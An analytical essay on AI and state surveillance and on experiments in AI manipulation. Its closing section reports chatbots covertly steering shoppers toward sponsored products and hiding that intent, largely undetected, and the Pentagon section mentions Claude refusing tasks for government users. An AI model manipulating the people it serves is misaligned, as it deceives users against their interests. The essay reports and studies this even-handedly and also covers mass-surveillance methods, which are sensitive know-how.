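For a long time, states could collect more surveillance data than they could analyse. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of the files Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), recalls that this was true of the agency. By his account, when the NSA had to justify its programme to Congress, it could show only that the system had helped to catch one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Similarly, London has cameras throughout the city, but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

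Language models change this by making reading cheap. Suppose 10 million people each write 1,000 words a day in messages and posts. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 100,000 words in a working day, so reading everything would take 100,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had slightly fewer full-time staff than that in 1989. The same text is about 13 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At ten cents per million tokens, roughly the price of a small commercial model, reading it all once would cost about $1,300 a day. Harder cases need better models, but even at a hundred times the price, the cost would be far below the wages of 100,000 readers. Encrypted messages remain unreadable unless the police get into somebody's phone.

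The models can also classify messages by meaning. A keyword search for "bomb" flags a teenager who says a film bombed but misses a plotter who calls a bomb "the package". A language model can usually tell these cases apart, translate slang and summarise a year of messages in a paragraph. Officials can also ask vaguer questions, such as which teachers in a town seem to resent the governor, without listing suspicious words in advance.

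### False alarms

Critics have long objected that mass surveillance overwhelms the police with false alarms. A government might watch 10 million people to find 1,000 terrorists, using software that flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software would flag 990 terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people, so only 9 per cent of the flags would be right. This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is so low. Innocent people outnumber terrorists by about 10,000 to one, so even a 0.1 per cent error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

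If an officer needs a day to check each flag, the 11,000 flags will keep 50 officers busy for a year. A language model could do a first check in hours. If it keeps 95 per cent of the real terrorists and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 940 terrorists and 500 innocent people remain. Now 65 per cent of the flags are right, but the check has missed another 50 terrorists. This only works if the second program makes different mistakes from the first. If both misread the same jokes or confuse people with the same name, the second might keep half of the false alarms, and then only 16 per cent of the flags would be right. Faster checking therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it. There are also so few past examples of terrorism to learn from that nobody can be sure of the 99 per cent figure.

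The objection is much weaker when there are many targets. If the government is looking for half a million people who have joined a protest, the same software correctly flags 495,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,500 other people, so 98 per cent of its flags are correct. A government that does not mind detaining innocent people can also skip checking the flags. Ball observes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it doesn't work as intended. Critics who relied on that assumption need a different argument against a system that finds protesters accurately.

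### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. "China's Algorithms of Repression" (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the phone app through which officials supplied the platform with information and received its instructions. Human Rights Watch and the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered the app and found that officials had to record details ranging from people's blood type and height to their religious practice. The app singled out 36 types of people for attention, including those who donated to mosques too enthusiastically, and treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, many of them ordinary messaging services. It could also send an officer to investigate a household's high electricity use.

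The platform covered every step from collecting data to acting on it, but much of its inference was crude. Some rules were simple conditions, such as one that called for investigating anyone who drove a car registered to another person. Officials also collected much of the data by hand, on visits to people's homes. The term "AI" fits the face-recognition cameras that fed the platform, but only loosely fits rules like these.

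In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents that included a police bulletin about one week in June 2017. In that week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. To the authorities these were hardly false alarms, since they regarded the behaviour itself as grounds for detention.

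The researchers examined an app from before 2019 and never saw the central software that determined whom to flag. More recent evidence concerns language models. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text, with instructions for a language model to pick out posts about sensitive subjects such as corruption, Taiwan and military affairs. The latest entries dated from December 2024, and the reporters could not establish who had built the database.

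OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned, include several requests for help with surveillance. The February 2025 report describes users, apparently in China, who had ChatGPT correct code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media. They claimed the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. A February 2026 report describes a user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had ChatGPT edit progress reports on a campaign to harass the government's critics abroad.

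These requests are good evidence of what some people wanted to build but weaker evidence of what anyone built, because OpenAI could seldom confirm that a proposed system existed. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, and agencies there can use domestic models that OpenAI cannot observe, so the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the scale of the practice. OpenAI also has an interest in looking vigilant and in presenting its Chinese competitors as dangerous.

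### American immigration enforcement and number plates

In the United States, much of the evidence comes from government documents. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data-analysis company Palantir about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, it would help the agency choose whom to arrest first, track who had left the country and manage deportation cases from start to finish. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide and an official's testimony. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. It therefore links data and makes some of the inferences, while officers act on the results.

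Agencies also use language models for some of their reading. WIRED reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's published inventory of its AI uses included a Palantir tool for handling tips from the public. The tool translates and summarises tips so that investigators can find the urgent ones faster. This helps an agency that receives more tips than its staff can read, but it also makes it practical to act on malicious or trivial tips that would once have gone unread.

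ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces in the street. 404 Media reported that the app gave two different wrong names for one woman. Nobody can calculate the app's error rate without knowing the total number of scans.

Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that photograph passing cars, and software that reads the number plates and recognises features such as colour and make. Departments that join its network can search each other's cameras, and officers must enter a reason for each search. In May 2025, 404 Media obtained records of these searches from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 that local and state police had made for federal agencies or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement. ICE had no contract of its own with Flock at the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, analysed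 records of more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had made hundreds of searches connected with protests.

Hundreds out of 12 million is a very small share, but it is a minimum, because many officers enter only a word such as "investigation" as their reason. Even a specific reason can be misleading. In 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that came out later described an investigation into the death of the fetus. Flock says its customers own the data and decide who to share it with. But as the Danville searches show, a town that refuses to work with ICE may still share its cameras with a department that does.

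### British intelligence agencies

British intelligence agencies publish far less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the campaign group released on 3 November 2026, uses leaks, procurement notices and public statements to piece together how they use AI. It concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The hedging is appropriate because few of the underlying facts are so specific. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in large amounts of data. In 2025 the government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. Neither fact shows whom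 the agencies watch. One of the group's more concrete examples of AI in use is a US government programme called "Catch and Revoke", which reportedly reviewed foreign students' social media accounts.

Privacy International's claims about the law are better supported. Britain has few rules written for AI, and the government exempts its intelligence agencies from many of those. The group infers that the agencies use AI with few guardrails. This slightly overstates the case, because under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 the agencies generally need a warrant, approved by an independent judicial commissioner, to keep and examine large sets of personal data. Parliament relaxed this requirement in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The safeguards mainly cover what data the agencies may hold and why they may examine it, and are less specific about what the agencies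 may use a model to infer from it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about whether the company could contractually forbid the American military from using its AI model, Claude, to watch Americans. Nobody has shown that the military did so. The parties agree on most of the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

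In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on its model Claude and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that, when used for surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

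What such a clause permits depends on the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. But brokers sell similar records that apps collect for advertisers, and government agencies have bought them without a warrant. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to commercially available data. It added that its staff had searched for Americans' locations in such data only five times in two and a half years. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

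Five searches in two and a half years is not mass surveillance, but Anthropic feared that AI could go through everybody's purchased records at once, "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. How much that rules out depends on what counts as surveillance. Tapping millions of phones without warrants would be illegal, but analysing millions of purchased location records might not be. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, amended it in early March to exclude deliberate monitoring of Americans through commercially acquired data. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some such limit from another supplier.

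On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

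Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. The Pentagon had praised Claude and granted Anthropic a security clearance while the restrictions were in force, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. A day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials then discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could impose a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott on a critic.

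The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided two to one on 25 September 2026. The second statute is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and that there was a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that the model would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

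The rulings conflict in large part because the statutes differ, but the judges also weighed similar facts differently. Lin noted that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in an operation, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

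Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had been concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

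The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander needs to know a model will not refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Thayer, who filed a brief in support of the Pentagon, criticises Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to that uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in their own work for the department. It also does not explain Trump's order to agencies with no military role, an order the D.C. Circuit did not have to defend.

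Anthropic is not neutral either. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business before a planned stock market listing. A reputation for refusing to spy on Americans may also win it other customers, so its account of its own motives deserves some caution. Its claim about purchased data does not depend on those motives, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had said much the same about the law five years earlier.

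On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation and the Pentagon can enforce the other (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

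Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about the whole population, so that question remains open. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning bears on the fear that rulers with AI will no longer need soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused orders. A developer can train a model to refuse some orders too, but if such training can make the developer a supply chain risk, firms that want government contracts have less reason to do it.

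### Existence, purpose and scale

Together, the four cases document tools for every step of surveillance, from collecting data to acting on it. The person who asked ChatGPT for help with a warning model for Uyghur travellers evidently intended to monitor them. The Pentagon's purpose is much less clear, because an organisation may refuse a restriction on principle without intending to do what it forbids.

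The cases are poor evidence of how common such surveillance is. American agencies publish contracts and often have to release records on request, so a count of documents would suggest that the United States watches its people more closely than China does. Leaks do not make up for this, since they depend on where a source was willing to take a risk. The cases also do not show how effective the systems are. The Xinjiang bulletin gives the number of people officials detained but not the number of attacks they prevented, if any, and Flock's records give an officer's reason for searching for a car but not whether finding it solved a crime. To learn whether surveillance reduces protest or crime, researchers have to compare places and periods with more of it to those with less.

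## Statistical studies of what AI surveillance does

Comparing protest numbers in cities with more and less surveillance would probably mislead, because police buy cameras and face recognition where they expect trouble. The best-equipped cities may have the most unrest even if the equipment works. Researchers therefore need a cause of protest, or of surveillance, that the local police did not choose. Most researchers who have found such a cause study China, and their data predate cheap language models.

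### Weather and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined three sets of records. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, counting public demands and threats of boycotts as well as protests. They searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from face-recognition firms. They then used software registrations to track what those firms later released. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

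When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police forces that had bought it then hired fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This fits the theory that AI can replace some of a ruler's human helpers, but it doesn't show that a ruler could do without patrol officers.

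To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can affect protest turnout but is outside police control. For example, on a day when protests are breaking out across China, a city with a thunderstorm may have a different turnout from a city with similar grievances and a dry evening. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere. The economists then checked whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

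Weather favourable to unrest had less effect in prefectures that had bought more face recognition. In a prefecture with average purchases, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where past purchases were one standard deviation higher, the same weather raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. For face recognition bought together with cameras, the effect fell from 0.91 to 0.34. The economists describe this as cutting the effect in half, but by the figures in their table the cut is more than 60 per cent. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

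The margins of error are wide, and for face recognition alone the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. A weaker link between weather and unrest also doesn't necessarily mean less unrest. Prefectures with more of both technologies had less unrest only when the weather clearly favoured protest. In average weather they had somewhat more, perhaps because their police had foreseen it.

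Unlike the weather, police purchases of face recognition were a choice, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge, so the cities that bought it may differ in other ways. They may, for example, have more competent governments, which calm people by other means. If so, purchases of AI by local hospitals, schools and banks should also be associated with a weaker effect of the weather on unrest, and the economists found no significant sign of that. However, the estimates for police purchases and for these other purchases are both imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Censorship could also distort the results, since a police force that is good at suppressing protest may also be good at suppressing news of it. The economists answer that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ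 in sensitivity. On balance this is good evidence that face recognition reduces unrest, though weaker than an experiment that gave it to randomly chosen cities.

### What the firms gained

Face recognition also improved because the police bought it. Beraja and colleagues call a police contract politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-median unrest, since they can't observe the motive. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. Contracts bring in money and can give firms access to large amounts of government data, which they can use to develop other products.

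Because firms that win police contracts may simply be better firms, the economists compared them with firms that had won other public contracts in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still released nearly ten more products. When the economists adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four, which was statistically significant in one version of the test but not in another. They think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because a valuable contract is one of the ways police spending helps a firm. Even so, the size of the benefit is less certain than the figure of 48.6 per cent suggests.

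"AI-tocracy" concludes that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the sales help AI firms improve it, and better AI makes later unrest easier to suppress. The paper explicitly does not claim that China's AI industry depends mainly on repression, or that the country's stability rests mainly on AI "(yet)". The Communist Party had governed for more than sixty years before the first contracts in the data.

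Those contracts end in 2019 and cover only software that recognises faces in a crowd, so they can't be used to measure what happens when a government can also have software read everyone's messages. The effect on protest may be larger now, or it may be smaller because protesters have learned to avoid the cameras.

### Arrests in place of welfare

Rulers can also prevent protest by keeping people content. Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), argues that they do so partly because they don't know whom to arrest. People who hate the government hide it, and mass arrests can turn even moderate citizens against a regime. Spending on things that benefit everybody, such as clinics and farm support, is safer because it leaves moderates with little reason to join the radicals. Surveillance can make targeted arrests cheaper than this spending. Suppose it costs 100 yuan a head to keep a town of 100,000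 people content, or 10 million yuan. If software can identify the 100 people who would organise a protest, and detaining each of them costs 20,000 yuan, the arrests cost only 2 million. Xu therefore predicts that as surveillance improves, targeted arrests will increase and general spending will fall.

The Chinese police introduced a surveillance programme called the Golden Shield Project at different times in different places, which makes the prediction testable. Its first phase linked population databases with identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished it later.

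Xu compared how much spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew in the early and late groups. This method attributes any extra growth in the early group to surveillance, on the assumption that spending in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It gives an increase of 11.6 per cent. A second method, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced who finished first, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The cost of the surveillance system doesn't explain the increase, because the central government paid most of it.

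The second phase added street cameras, in waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. For this phase Xu counted political prisoners, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database kept by a commission of the US Congress. Counties with the new cameras had about 0.1 more detentions a year than the others. The average was only 0.13 per county, so this is an increase of about 70 per cent, which Xu calls almost a doubling. The increase remains without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the two groups of counties had about the same number of prisoners again. The police may have had few dissidents left to arrest, or dissidents may have learned to hide.

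The evidence that surveillance replaced welfare is more mixed. After 2005, welfare spending in the early counties still grew, but it was about 31 million yuan lower than the trend in the other counties would predict, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. Counties with cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but there was no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. Xu also takes lower grain and cotton harvests as a sign that the government was giving farmers less support. Harvests are a poor measure of that, because the cameras went up mainly in towns, where farming may have been shrinking anyway.

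The spending figures cover only two years after the first phase. The early prefectures are the ones the ministry rewarded for excellent work, so their police may have been more ambitious in other ways. Much of that phase consisted of databases and keyword searches that hardly count as AI. Xu's evidence that surveillance led to more arrests is stronger than the evidence that it led rulers to cut welfare.

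### Cameras with and without face recognition

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper of August 2026, tries to separate the effect of cameras that only film a public square from that of systems that also identify the people in it, since the two may prevent protest in different ways. The study used software to detect cameras in 8.2 million street-view images taken at 577,637 places in China, and compared the resulting map with the locations of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought face recognition.

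Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. It reduced protests only within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* attributes the local effect to people avoiding protesting in front of cameras, and the citywide difference to face recognition, which lets the police find organisers before a protest grows.

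This agrees with the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras did little on their own. But other researchers have had little time to check the conference paper, and its result for whole cities is a correlation. Rich cities, for instance, can afford more face recognition and may have fewer protests because their residents are better off.

### Exports

Chinese firms also sell surveillance AI abroad. According to Beraja and colleagues, firms with politically motivated police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other public contracts. Only about 1 per cent of the police contractors exported at all, so the effect is large but rests on very few firms.

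In "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), the same four economists studied which countries buy the technology. They counted 201 Chinese export deals for face recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Their political institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchase. The software may have contributed, but a government that already intends to crack down has more reason to buy it.

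Democracies also buy AI surveillance. In "The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance" (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 per cent of the advanced democracies and 37 per cent of the closed autocracies. The share may be higher among democracies because they are richer or more open about what they buy. Neither study measures how governments used the systems.

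### Keeping quiet

Surveillance may also silence people whom the police never arrest. In "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked the monthly readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Readership fell by nearly 30 per cent after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the Snowden files. Because reading an encyclopaedia is legal, many of the readers who stayed away were probably avoiding suspicion more than punishment. The timing fits a chilling effect well, but this was a single event, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

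"The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance" (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring areas of East Germany where the Stasi had different numbers of informers. Long after reunification, people in areas that had had more informers still trusted one another less and earned less. Surveillance by software might do less damage of this kind. Any friend or colleague could be an informer, so people had reason to distrust everyone they knew, whereas a camera gives them no such reason.

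Many Chinese people say they support surveillance, but their support depends partly on what they know about it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online experiments with 2,133 people in spring 2023. Everyone read that surveillance helps catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses surveillance to monitor citizens, others read that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and a third group read both. One of the examples was the use of Covid health codes to stop people from withdrawing their own money from banks.

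On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 3.3 for cameras in housing estates, 2.7 for tracking phones and 2.2 for analysing what people do on their phones. Reading about both monitoring and repression lowered support for public cameras by 0.12 points and for phone tracking by 0.27. "Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China" (2022), by Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, describes an earlier experiment on 750 Chinese students. The students' support for the social credit system, which rates people's and firms' conduct, fell when they learned how the state could use it for repression. Telling them that it helped to maintain order did not raise support.

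Chen and Zhan conclude that a government that intrudes too far may provoke resistance. This goes beyond their evidence, because they asked people what they support, not what they would do. The participants were mostly young internet users, and some may have hidden their real opinions. Even those who read about monitoring and repression largely supported public cameras. The government could not easily prevent the loss of support through secrecy alone, because the researchers took their examples from state media reports.

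### Effects on crime

There is some evidence for the benefit that every participant read about, catching criminals. "CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention", by Eric Piza and colleagues (2019), reviewed forty years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and larger where someone watched the screens. There was no clear effect on violent crime. The economist Mikael Priks (2015) studied the Stockholm underground, using the different times at which stations received cameras to estimate their effect. He found about 25 per cent less crime at stations in the city centre, though some of it had moved to surrounding areas.

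Most of these cameras had no face recognition, and there is less evidence on face recognition itself. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 in "Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities" (2024). They found that homicide and other serious violence fell in cities where police adopted the technology, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. In 2022, some of the same researchers had linked police use of face recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests overall. Cities choose when to adopt the technology, often along with other reforms, so the fall in violence may have other causes.

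London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts among about three million faces scanned. That error rate is very low, but the number of arrests doesn't show whether crime fell, or how many of these people the police would have caught anyway.

Face recognition quite possibly reduces both burglary and protest. A fall in burglary is a benefit even under a dictatorship, but it does not make the loss of protest less serious. The public can't easily accept one use and refuse the other, because both rely on the same cameras and software, and the police decide whose faces to look for.

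### Democracies and lock-in

Among these studies, only the survey experiments used random assignment, and they measured opinions. The best causal evidence of effects on behavior supports the finding that face recognition weakens unrest in China, followed by the finding that arrests rose after the cameras arrived. The results on exports and the comparison of whole cities in *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* are correlations.

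None of these studies measures whether face recognition reduces protest in a democracy. In Xu's theory, surveillance works because the police can detain people they identify as opponents. Courts, newspapers and elections make such detentions much harder, so the effect on protest should be smaller where these institutions function well. Self-censorship does not require arrests, and the fall in Wikipedia readership suggests it can also happen in a democracy.

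*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The features that help authoritarian rule were much the same in democracies and autocracies, although the researchers had expected them to differ greatly. These features included centralised personal data, gaps in the law and human checks that users ignored. The researchers chose the systems partly because they were surveillance or predictive policing tools, so the comparison cannot show how common such features are. They also did not measure effects on protest. The comparison suggests that democracies depend more on their institutions than on software design to prevent misuse.

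Even in China, suppressing protest is not the same as making a regime permanent. *AI-tocracy* estimates effects on unrest within a single quarter, and it finds that with one standard deviation more face recognition, weather favourable to protest still had about three-quarters of its effect. In November 2022, two years after the paper's data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and within weeks the government had dropped most of them. Dictatorships also face threats other than protest, such as succession disputes and generals turning against the ruler, which face recognition in the streets does nothing to prevent.

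A lack of protest also does not mean that people are content. East Germans lived under some of the closest surveillance in history and mostly kept their opinions to themselves until 1989, when they discovered how many others shared them. The regime collapsed within months. Software that reads private messages might have warned the Stasi earlier, so the East German case does not prove that a similar collapse would happen today. But if Xu is right that rulers use surveillance to save money on welfare, they also give moderate citizens more reason to be dissatisfied, and would then depend even more on the surveillance continuing to work.

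## Experiments on whether AI can manipulate people

The experimental evidence on consumer manipulation is much better than the evidence on surveillance, because researchers can randomly assign shoppers to chatbots and see what they choose, but nobody can randomly assign police cameras to cities. The main weakness of the consumer experiments is that, for ethical reasons, the losses are small or imaginary.

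### Steering shoppers

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which people chose between two products while using a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant asked about their preferences and covertly argued for one of the products. By varying which product it favoured, the researchers estimated that about 36 per cent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other one. About 39 per cent did not notice the steering, but it also worked on people who did. The purchase was hypothetical, and many participants may have had no strong preference to begin with.

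Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies and tested them on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated replies containing unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called them manipulative and intrusive.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the task more like real shopping. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. A fifth of the books were randomly labelled "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20 per cent of the time. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every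 book neutrally, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 per cent. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did, almost 39 percentage points more than on the search page. The results were similar for models from five different developers.

Only 22.3 per cent of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers also told it to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), but only 14.6 per cent noticed any bias. The chatbots seldom invented facts. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but people chose a sponsored book mainly when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly.

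To test labelling as a remedy, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 per cent still chose a promoted product, 5.7 points fewer than in the group without labels. The researchers conclude that labels are not enough, but the margin of error on that drop is about seven points either way, so the labels may have cut the effect by as much as 12 points or not at all. The group with labels also took part a few weeks later than the other group, which makes the comparison less reliable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment from July, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces persuasion. It used issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so its result may not apply to shopping.

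The book experiment is much better evidence of hidden steering than of harm. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most of these participants seem to have been no worse off, which may be because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. A real seller would have more reason to promote whatever earns the highest margin.

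*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examines recommendations that would clearly leave the customer worse off. It cites an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after a mild nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In its own tests of twelve models, a short request from the user, such as asking for a table, largely prevented this. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI. The tests did not measure what people then booked. Shoppers can apparently protect themselves with very little effort, but only if they suspect something, and most people in the book experiment did not.

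### Assistants that give harmful advice

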